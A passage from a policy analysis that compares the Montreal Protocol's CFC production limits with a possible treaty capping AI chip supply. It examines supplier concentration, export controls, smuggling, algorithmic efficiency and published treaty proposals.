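However, a government has less control over a design team than over a factory, because engineers can move to another country and a chip design is a set of files. South Korea has AI chip start-ups such as FuriosaAI, and the Taiwanese firms that help to design custom chips already know how to prepare a processor for TSMC. If Washington limited American designers and Taiwan did not limit TSMC, a foreign company could order wafers from the same production lines. The company would probably need years to match Nvidia's chips and software, but before then it could sell to customers who could no longer buy enough from Nvidia.

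Washington does have some influence over such a newcomer. The two largest suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and a company would find it very difficult to design a leading accelerator without them.

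## The case that no layer matches

EUV machines, advanced packaging, HBM and accelerator design are all more concentrated than world CFC production was. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that having few producers was not enough to bring about the agreement on CFCs, and that the other conditions that helped are missing in chips. When Dlal (2024) praised the Montreal Protocol in a short forum post as a great example of international cooperation, a reader replied that the ozone problem had been exceptionally easy because the industry was concentrated, there were very few plants and the technology was easy to replace. The reader warned against using the treaty as a guide to harder problems such as climate change and AI.

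The dates support the point about small numbers. DuPont's share of the world industry was, if anything, larger in the mid-1970s, when it fought regulation, than in 1986, when it stopped opposing it, so something other than its share must explain the change.

### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat to health or the environment, but meanwhile it argued against any restriction. It spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were on sale. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research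 into substitutes.

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 reopened the question. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and almost every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone. They recommended holding production at its current level. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont said publicly that it would support international limits.

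DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company also saw a commercial opportunity, and their evidence is good. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, when the American aerosol ban left producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, a quarter of the old tonnage would bring in 25% more revenue. Buyers would pay that much only if they could no longer get CFCs, and only governments could ensure that. Buyers were unlikely to resist hard, since the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

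DuPont also had reason to fear a strict American law. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. A treaty that halved production over a decade and also bound the European producers was clearly better for DuPont. Even so, the company's support depended on assurances from American officials that its European rivals would gain no advantage. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

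CFC substitutes were not ready in 1986. DuPont revived its research on them that year and committed over $30 million to it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest such effort in the industry. The 1989 figure was about 7.5% of its $600 million in annual CFC sales, a lot to spend on replacing a product that made so little profit.

The producers shared the cost of testing substitutes for CFCs. In late 1987 and early 1988 they set up two joint programmes, one on the substitutes' environmental effects and one on their toxicity. Thirteen CFC producers from around the world were founding members, and there were seventeen members by the mid-1990s. Eight producers split the $2 million to $3 million cost of testing one substitute, HCFC-141b, and hoped to have results in five years instead of six or seven, according to *The Scientist*'s *Industry Briefs*. They still competed to be first with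 a manufacturing process.

These programmes began after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, so they cannot explain why it came about, but they help to explain why governments could tighten it so quickly. Falkner argues that the negotiators never seriously considered running their own research, so what they thought was feasible depended on what the chemical companies could make.

DuPont's plan only partly worked. Electronics companies replaced CFC-113 with water-based cleaning, or changed their process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made from scarce CFCs and also limited some of the substitutes. But DuPont made its decision in 1986 because it expected good profits.

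### What a chip supplier could sell instead

DuPont could afford to take the risk. CFCs brought in about 2% of its total sales, which were around $30 billion a year in the late 1980s. Nvidia earned $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue from data centres in the three months to July 2026, or 92.5%, rising to 93% the following quarter. At constant prices, halving CFC sales would have cut DuPont's revenue by about 1%, while halving data-centre sales would cut Nvidia's by 46%.

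Nvidia has no obvious replacement for its income from accelerators. The rest of the company brought in $8.2 billion in the October quarter. The accelerators are also far more profitable than CFCs were, and Nvidia has already promised to buy large quantities of parts for future ones.

A limit would cost Nvidia less than these figures imply, because scarce chips would sell for more. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make and earns $75. If a treaty halved the number of chips, Nvidia would need to earn $150 on each, and so charge $175, to keep the same gross profit. Some buyers would probably pay that, though nobody knows how many. Governments might then tax the gain, as Congress did with CFCs, and Nvidia would still lose the growth it expects.

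The closest thing to a CFC substitute is a chip with built-in controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes several such controls, including caps on the number of calculations a chip can contribute to training a model and licences a chip would need to keep working. If a treaty required data centres to replace chips that lacked such controls, designers could sell a new generation of hardware to all their existing customers, which would give Nvidia a motive like DuPont's.

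The idea has two problems. The controls that need hardware changes are not ready, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. The new chip would also be as capable as the old one, so its safety would depend on who issued the licences and whether anyone could break the lock. The CFC substitutes needed no such supervision once they were in a refrigerator.

The sceptics' argument about incentives is strongest for Nvidia, which designs accelerators, and much weaker for the memory makers. High-bandwidth memory is a small part of their memory business, and they could switch the wafers to ordinary memory. TSMC and ASML also have large customers outside AI.

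Governments can also act without a company's consent. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). American export controls, which Nvidia has opposed, are a large part of the reason. But losing one market while the others boomed was easier for Nvidia than accepting a limit on all of them would be, and it would lobby harder against such a limit.

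### The stock already sold

A limit on production does not affect what is already in use. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated how much CFC-11 and CFC-12 was still inside equipment and foam at the end of 1981, but its columns do not subtract correctly.

| World total, 1981, million kilograms | CFC-11 | CFC-12 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production during the year | 310.1 | 449.2 | 759.3 |
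| Not yet released, as listed | 712.9 | 848.7 | 1,561.6 |
| All past production minus all past releases | 633.8 | 654.8 | 1,288.6 |

The listed stock equals 2.1 years of production, while subtracting releases from production gives 1.7 years. The Association's more detailed tables explain most of the difference. They divide the reporting companies' output into four kinds of use and add up what remained in each. For CFC-12, the amounts assigned to the four uses total 7,287 million kilograms, but the companies made only 7,109 million. The surplus of 178 million kilograms equals the gap between the two estimates of these companies' stock, and the surplus for CFC-11 also equals its gap. The listed stock is therefore too high. The subtraction may be too low, because the release figures come from the same inflated quantities. The true stock was probably between the two.

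The stock of AI chips is about the same size relative to output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, of which Epoch AI thinks about 16 million were running. If the number sold also tripled in 2025, it rose by 13.3 million from 6.7 million, and the stock equalled 1.5 years of additions. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the stock at the end of 2026 would equal 1.6 years of additions, far less than the six years for EUV machines.

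The important difference is that a kilogram of CFC-12 in a car's air conditioner could leak out only once, while an accelerator can train one model after another until it fails or its owner replaces it. A government that stopped all chip production would therefore still face all the existing computing capacity the next day.

That capacity would shrink slowly. Chips fail because repeated heating and cooling strains their connections and their memory develops faults. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s in 2024. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year, and half would remain after seven years. The real loss should be lower, since a restart or repair clears many faults.

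Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. A freeze on new chips would remove much of the reason to replace old ones, so owners would probably keep them longer. Two-thirds of the computing power at the end of 2025 had been sold that year, and most of it should still work in 2030. Ageing chips do help a treaty, but they help more over a decade than over two or three years.

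Registering chips could work sooner. The CFC stock was too scattered for any government to list. About three-quarters of the reporting companies' unreleased CFC-11 was in closed-cell foam, much of it insulation, and 87% of the CFC-12 was in refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. By contrast, five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they know where their chips are.

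A registry that covered only those five would still miss about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore also track chips from the factory through each later owner, require sellers to check their customers, and verify the chips' location after the sale. For chips sold before such rules existed, inspectors would have to reconstruct ownership from sales records, and they would have the most difficulty with smaller cloud companies and resellers.

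### Smuggling and rented chips

CFC smuggling grew as the treaty took effect. Developing countries could legally make CFCs for another ten years, and Russia continued to produce them. American buyers needed CFCs to refill old equipment, and they paid a tax on legal supplies that reached $5.35 a pound in 1995. A smuggler who evaded the tax saved about $160 on a 30-pound cylinder. UNEP later estimated that illegal trade made up 12% to 20% of world trade in ozone-depleting chemicals in the mid-1990s. Its estimate of illegal trade in CFCs alone in 2006 was 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes.

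Chips are more tempting to smuggle than CFCs were. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and has sold for more than $250,000. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is 3.5% of the four million Hopper-generation chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Prosecutors have documented far less. In the largest American case made public in 2025, they described exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, less than 0.2% of what Nvidia's data-centre business now earns in a quarter.

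These estimates put chip smuggling below CFC smuggling at its height as a share of trade, although they are uncertain enough that the two could be similar. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of all AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate relies on customs records, so it may miss some smuggled chips, but the controls have evidently left China with a small share.

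The CFC trade had no equivalent to chip rental, which lets a company use chips in another country without moving them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. This was generally legal at the time because American export rules covered the shipment of chips but put few limits on who rented them afterwards. A treaty would have to cover rental from the start. Cloud providers are easier to supervise than smugglers because they have contracts, bills and records of how many chips each customer uses.

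*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that smugglers and brokers will get round any single point of control. It recommends combining limits on computing power with checks on who uses advanced models and cloud services. The article calls smuggling "reportedly widespread" but gives no quantities, so it does not show whether there is enough smuggling to defeat a limit. Its examples also come from controls that one country imposed on a rival. A treaty that included China would face less smuggling, since much of the present demand comes from buyers the rules exclude.

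How much leakage matters depends on the kind of harm. Each tonne of CFCs did roughly the same damage, so the ozone treaty could prevent most of it even if a tenth of the trade escaped the rules. This is why the treaty worked despite a black market. AI may be different, because one unauthorised training run might produce a dangerous system. A small leak of chips would then be enough to cause the harm, provided that someone could gather them in one place.

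Chips are harder to detect than CFCs in one respect. Smuggled and illegally made CFCs end up in the air, where monitoring stations measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. No instrument can measure the world's computing this way, but a large cluster needs a lot of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the chips then in use needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A hundred thousand smuggled H100s running together would draw about 70 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide from a grid operator, though a few thousand would be easy to hide.

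### Falling computing needs

The number of chips an evader needs depends on the state of AI research. An H100 can theoretically perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At 40% of that speed, about 1,600 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for training a model. A training run a hundred times larger would need about 160,000 H100s.

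Better algorithms and training methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, but estimates of the rate vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests and found that the computing power needed for the same score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from five to fourteen months.

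Two estimates from 2025 differ widely. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 by removing them from small models one at a time. These innovations and others from the literature together accounted for a saving of less than a hundredfold at that scale. Most of the gain in larger models came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage grows with model size. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty on superintelligence, instead compared the first model to reach a certain score with later, cheaper models that matched it. In a quick, tentative analysis, he put the saving at 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025.

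| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needs | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | less than 1.5 times | more than 5 years |
| Ho, slow end of range | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| Ho, central estimate | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Ho, fast end of range | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| Scher, low | 16 times | 10 months |
| Scher, high | 60 times | 7 months |

A fixed ceiling could therefore become ten times too high in seven months or remain useful for several years. The estimates measure different things, and Scher's method includes the gains that later models make by learning from earlier ones. For example, developers often train a small model on a larger model's output, which saves a great deal of computing power only if the larger model already exists. The rate would probably fall if a treaty stopped developers from building more capable models to copy.

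Newer chips add to the problem because they are improving in ways that a count of operations does not capture. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would not have limited the additional growth, a factor of about 1.8 in one year. The Montreal Protocol did not face this problem, because a kilogram of CFC-12 destroyed as much ozone in 1998 as in 1987.

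Chatham House offers the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that developers can adapt to a chip shortage, because it released a competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek still needed Nvidia's hardware. It reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier version of the export rules. DeepSeek used the chips very efficiently, but a larger number would have let it do more.

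A treaty could adjust its ceiling as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it regularly, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's test results with less computing power. They would leave a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in parliament.

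This approach would not affect most users of AI chips while the ceiling stayed high. A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations would affect only the few sites that draw around 100 megawatts. At 10²⁵ operations, a cluster using about one megawatt could break the rule, and thousands of companies and universities could assemble one. Each time regulators lowered the ceiling, they would have more sites to inspect, until they had to monitor many small users, which the Montreal Protocol avoided by limiting production.

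## How many firms and states would have to agree at each layer

The concentration of supply determines how many companies and governments would have to agree to a limit, but not whether they would be willing. For CFCs and for every layer of the chip supply chain, the number of firms needed can be counted the same way, given a target share of supply to cover. One useful target is two-thirds, the share the Montreal Protocol required before it could take effect, although the Protocol measured consumption rather than supply. The other is 90%, which is closer to what a working limit would need, since suppliers outside an agreement can expand.

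In high-bandwidth memory, two firms are enough to cover two-thirds of the market, but covering 90% takes all three suppliers. In the last quarter of 2025 SK Hynix had 57%, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, so the top two had 79% together. The shares have changed a good deal since then, but the number of firms needed hasn't. The two leaders had 83% between them in the second quarter of 2026, and about 80% in the third if their shares were equal. SK Hynix came close to reaching two-thirds alone in the second quarter of 2025, with 64%. All three will be needed for 90% as long as the smallest keeps more than a tenth of the market.

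| Layer and date | Firms for two-thirds | Firms for 90% | Governments for two-thirds | Governments for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, world, 1986 | 6–11 | 15–16 | 2 | 4 |
| CFCs, United States, 1986 | 2 | 3–4 | 1 | 1 |
| EUV machines, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Immersion DUV machines, 2026 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Advanced processors, Q2 2026 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Advanced packaging, 2025 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 |
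| HBM, Q2 2026 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| AI accelerators, by computing power, Q2 2026 | 2 | 3–4 | 1 | 1 |

For CFCs, the table counts the governments with plants on their territory and treats the EEC as one government. For chips, it counts the governments of the countries where the firms are headquartered.

The ranges come from gaps in the data. Nobody published world CFC shares by firm, so the first row uses the two hypothetical markets behind the estimate of the world HHI. In the more concentrated one, it takes six firms to reach two-thirds of the market and fifteen to reach 90%. In the other, where every firm except DuPont is the same size, it takes eleven and sixteen. TSMC's shares of advanced processors and packaging are so close to 90% that the count could be one or two firms. The same is true of ASML's share of immersion machines if Nikon has about a tenth. Among accelerator designers, Nvidia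 and Google together supply 88% of the computing power, and Amazon brings the total past 90%. If the designers missing from Epoch AI's estimate had 5%, AMD would be needed too.

At every chip layer, far fewer firms would have to agree than in the world CFC industry. The counts for HBM and accelerators are almost identical to those for the American CFC industry, with two firms making up two-thirds of supply and three or four making up 90%.

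The Protocol's two-thirds condition was based on consumption. In 1986, the EEC and the United States together accounted for less than two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the United States alone has received about 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022. On that estimate, US participation would be both necessary and sufficient to meet the same condition in a chip treaty.

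### Governments that could enforce a limit and governments that could defeat one

A government can have legal power over a firm through the firm's head office, its plants in that government's territory, or suppliers it cannot replace. One willing government with this kind of power may be enough to enforce a limit. But any government whose firms make the same product, or could make it in their existing plants, can defeat the limit by letting them do so. Each of these governments has to agree to the limit or be compelled to follow it.

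| Layer | Could enforce a limit, and through what | Could defeat one |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, world, 1986 | Each producer state, through its own plants | EEC, United States, Soviet Union |
| EUV machines | Netherlands (ASML), Germany (mirrors and lasers), United States (light sources) | None at present |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands (ASML) and Japan (Nikon), acting together | Japan, China (with machines it already has) |
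| Advanced processors | Taiwan (TSMC's plants), United States (machines and design software), Netherlands (EUV machines and service) | South Korea, United States, China |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan (TSMC's packaging lines) | South Korea, United States, China |
| HBM | United States (Micron, and machines), South Korea (Samsung and SK Hynix) | South Korea, United States, China |
| AI accelerators | United States (the designers), Taiwan (TSMC's plants) | Taiwan, China |

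In 1986, no government could close another country's CFC plants by withholding a part. An agreement to cover 90% of supply would have failed if the EEC, the United States or the Soviet Union had stayed out, because each made more than a tenth of the total. In contrast, any one of three governments could stop the supply of EUV machines, and nobody could restart it.

In several rows, the United States could either help enforce a limit or undermine it. It could cut off TSMC's access to American machines, but if Taiwan agreed to a limit and the United States did not, it could also let Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants keep producing. China could in principle defeat a limit at most layers, though its output is still small. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend 950 processors with DUV machines. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites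 industry insiders who put the yield from this method at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

### How one state can act on foreign firms

American power over other countries' plants depends largely on the foreign direct product rule. Ordinary export rules require an American licence for a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule can require one even for a product with no American parts, if the factory used American technology, software or machines to make it.

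TSMC's processors meet that description. Its customers lay out their circuits with American design software, and machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research deposit and etch the layers. In May 2020 the United States applied the rule to Huawei, which was then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and sent the last shipments that September, without Taiwan's government having to pass a law. A firm that breaks the rule risks fines, seizure of its assets and loss of American technology, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

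Congress is considering a wider use of the rule in the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, which would apply to allied companies that make chipmaking equipment. As introduced in the House in April 2026, it would give officials 60 days to list the equipment and factories that matter, and 150 days to persuade allied governments to match American controls on China and a few other countries. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not matched the controls, Washington would impose them on that ally's exports, either directly or by restricting the American components inside the machines. For ASML, those components include the light sources made by its San Diego subsidiary. Washington could lift the controls on an ally whose rules became as strict, and the act would expire after five years.

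The bill also widens the definition of an American product to include foreign items with any controlled American content, and items containing chips that officials presume were made with American technology. Since American machines or software help to make almost every chip, the chip test alone would cover nearly any modern machine with electronics.

American reach is still limited, partly because Washington cannot block sales of machines whose American content falls below a set threshold. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was due to receive an EUV machine that fell below it. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter post by a Trump supporter who opposes the bill, the secretary of state raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch export licence lapsed and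 the machine never shipped, but Washington had needed the Dutch government's consent to stop the sale.

The rule also works better on goods than on people. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron hire most of their Chinese field engineers locally, so if the companies withdrew, the factories could hire those engineers directly. Unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts. In ChinaTalk's view, the engineers and copied parts would let Chinese factories keep many of their etching and deposition machines running, while the loss of lithography machines might stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years. The rule is weakest against a company such as Huawei, which has little legal access to American goods left to lose.

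Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States, because cutting ASML off from American technology would endanger the supply of EUV machines to Intel, Micron and TSMC, and with it the production of Nvidia's processors. The threat is therefore most believable when the United States demands something small, such as that ASML give up part of its Chinese sales.

Allies can also refuse. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk considers the precedent weak, because talks about chip equipment have gone on for years and the Dutch and Japanese already accept the American rule as a way to stop smuggling. It expected the dispute to be minor compared with the allies'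 other grievances. The Dutch reaction in late 2026 suggests this was too optimistic.

### What agreement on the export controls has taken

The controls on chip exports to China are the best available test of how hard it is to get these governments to agree. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that the American rules rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and attributes their cooperation to a shared concern about China and their alliances with the United States. A limit would need the agreement of the same five governments, including the United States, but its supporters would have to give them other reasons to agree.

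On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also required American citizens to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. American toolmakers lost sales that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still make. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect on 23 July, nine and a half months after the American rules. The Dutch controls on the best immersion machines followed on 1 September, though ASML could ship some of the restricted machines under existing licences until the end of the year.

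Gaps in the rules probably mattered more than the delay. Chinese companies could still buy older immersion machines, and they did. Hindustan Times reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, so they must have acquired more than half of them after the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. The Netherlands did not take over licensing for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, until September 2024, a year after its first controls. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in China that they can no longer sell there, while American toolmakers may not service the advanced factories.

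South Korea has taken part mainly through its companies. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory plants in China, and in October 2022 Washington gave them a year's permission to keep supplying those plants with American equipment. It made the permission indefinite in 2023, withdrew it in August 2025, effective at the end of that year, and then granted licences for 2026. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of HBM to China, including stacks made in South Korea. The MATCH Act would keep an exemption for existing factories in China that remain foreign-owned, including the Korean plants.

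In Taiwan, too, the companies moved before the government. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of the American rule, but Taiwan did not put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted customers until June 2025.

US policy has become less predictable since then. President Trump scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, days before it would have limited chip imports for most of the world. His administration then allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25% charge and a case-by-case review. Chatham House argues that such reversals make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. An ally could give up sales to match an American rule that the US later drops.

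The policy tightened again in November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to large clusters of chips in other countries and Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval was necessary agreed to include three bills in the annual defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking exported chips. The MATCH Act would now require toolmakers to get American permission for servicing, which an earlier version banned. None of the three had become law. A year earlier Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a similar bill from the same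 package. Counting the United States as a single party therefore leaves out the companies and factions that influence its policy.

The Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act more strongly than to any earlier American request. It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Nine days later it argued that the bill went too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters, and the European Commission joined the Dutch in asking Congress to drop the bill. The Dutch would rather license sales case by case (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*).

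ASML has a lot of money at stake. China provided 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. IO+ quotes its finance chief as saying that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. That figure probably includes lost machine sales, since service and upgrades for all of ASML's customers brought in only a quarter of its sales in 2025.

### China's power over minerals

China can restrict mineral exports to punish those who join a coalition against it. It produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Akimitsu gives rare-earth processing a concentration index of 8,100, the same as for advanced packaging. AI processors are mostly silicon, but the power supplies in data centres increasingly use gallium nitride, and rare-earth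 magnets help move wafers inside lithography machines.

China has used this position after American measures. In December 2024, after the Biden administration had widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths after Trump announced new tariffs, and in October it greatly widened those restrictions. China partly modelled the October rules on the American foreign direct product rule. A product made outside China could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, and exports for making the most advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval.

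China's mineral controls worked, at least for a time. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules and the ban on the three metals for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that extended its restrictions to companies affiliated with blacklisted Chinese firms. The Straits Times credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down.

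The suspensions are short and easy to reverse. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth rules to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the pause on the metals ban to 27 January. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the ban on exports to American military users stayed in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that ordinary licensing requirements for these minerals also remain. China therefore keeps the means to cut off supplies again within weeks, and it can see from licence applications who buys what.

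China's control of minerals would give it much less leverage against a limit that applied to everyone. If China withheld gallium to punish the United States and its allies, they would make fewer chips and machines, which a production limit already pushes them to do. China could use the threat to make an ally leave the agreement, but it would still need its own factories to produce the missing accelerators.

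### Denying chips to a rival and limiting everyone

The governments that wrote the Montreal Protocol cut their own production of CFCs. The chip export controls, by contrast, restrict China but let American companies buy as many accelerators as they can afford. The controls are evidence that a few governments can cooperate to deny chips to a rival, but only weak evidence that the same governments would limit themselves.

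A general limit would also shift the losses. Under the export controls, most of the cost to allies falls on toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, while American AI companies gain from a weaker competitor. Under a general limit, Nvidia and its American customers would lose the most. The Dutch government might find that fairer, but the limit would be much harder to pass in Washington. American law would also need to change, because the foreign direct product rule can stop TSMC from shipping processors to Shanghai but does not provide a way to cap the number that American companies import and use.

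Belfield's five governments are enough to deny China most advanced chips, but a general limit would probably need China as a sixth member. This is true even though Chinese suppliers are too small to be needed to reach either two-thirds or 90%. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, they estimated that the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. Their draft treaty therefore begins with the two countries on a joint executive council and adds others later. Few American politicians would accept a limit on Nvidia while Huawei stayed free to grow, much as DuPont wanted assurances that its European rivals would gain no advantage.

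Denying exports can still be useful as part of an agreed limit. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and a country could escape the ban by joining. China has no such choice under the export controls. Belfield proposes adding one through a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that accepted safeguards from an international AI agency. The scheme would start with a registry, and Belfield thinks reports from just six companies, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, could be enough to make it work. Audits and security features built into the chips would follow, and members would cut off states outside the scheme only as the last step.

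Belfield acknowledges that critics have long called the nuclear treaty unfair because it lets some states keep weapons and forbids them to others, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might make the same complaint about chips. Belfield also expects the AI agency to start with American allies and without China. Until China joined, the agreement would still be a coalition against it, though it would also bind its members to safety rules.

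Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls also reduce the number of governments that have to admit inspectors, by keeping chips concentrated in a few countries. This helps only while the excluded countries cannot make enough chips of their own.

Belfield also compares chips with nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that coordinates nuclear export rules, controls a list of items with both civilian and weapons uses. Each item has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Those single steps are therefore easier to control, but the comparison is little evidence of how many governments would limit their own output. The group's 48 governments mostly agreed to withhold goods from others. This suggests that export denial can work with many more than three makers, provided that their governments want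 it.

### What the treaty proposals ask of each layer

Most published proposals for an AI treaty would count chips but not limit how many are produced. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. The table lists the measures that affect the supply chain.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Registry of where chips are | 7 |
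| Tracking of newly made chips | 6 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Inspections of chip factories | 3 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |
| Caps on chip production | 2 |

Only the last measure resembles the Protocol's limits. Only the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues include it, and they are also the only two with export controls on equipment. The others would let the supply of chips grow and try to control how owners use them. This would be much less demanding for TSMC or Nvidia, because a company that reports its output can keep selling it, but more demanding for inspectors and data-centre owners, who would have to account for every chip after it is sold.

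Koopmanschap and Barten describe their own regime, which they consider technically sufficient. Inspectors would follow each new accelerator from the factory through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. Governments would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track, and would by default refuse transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the regime. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside commercial and legal obstacles and claim only that such a halt is possible. The small number of firms and states at each layer supports that claim.

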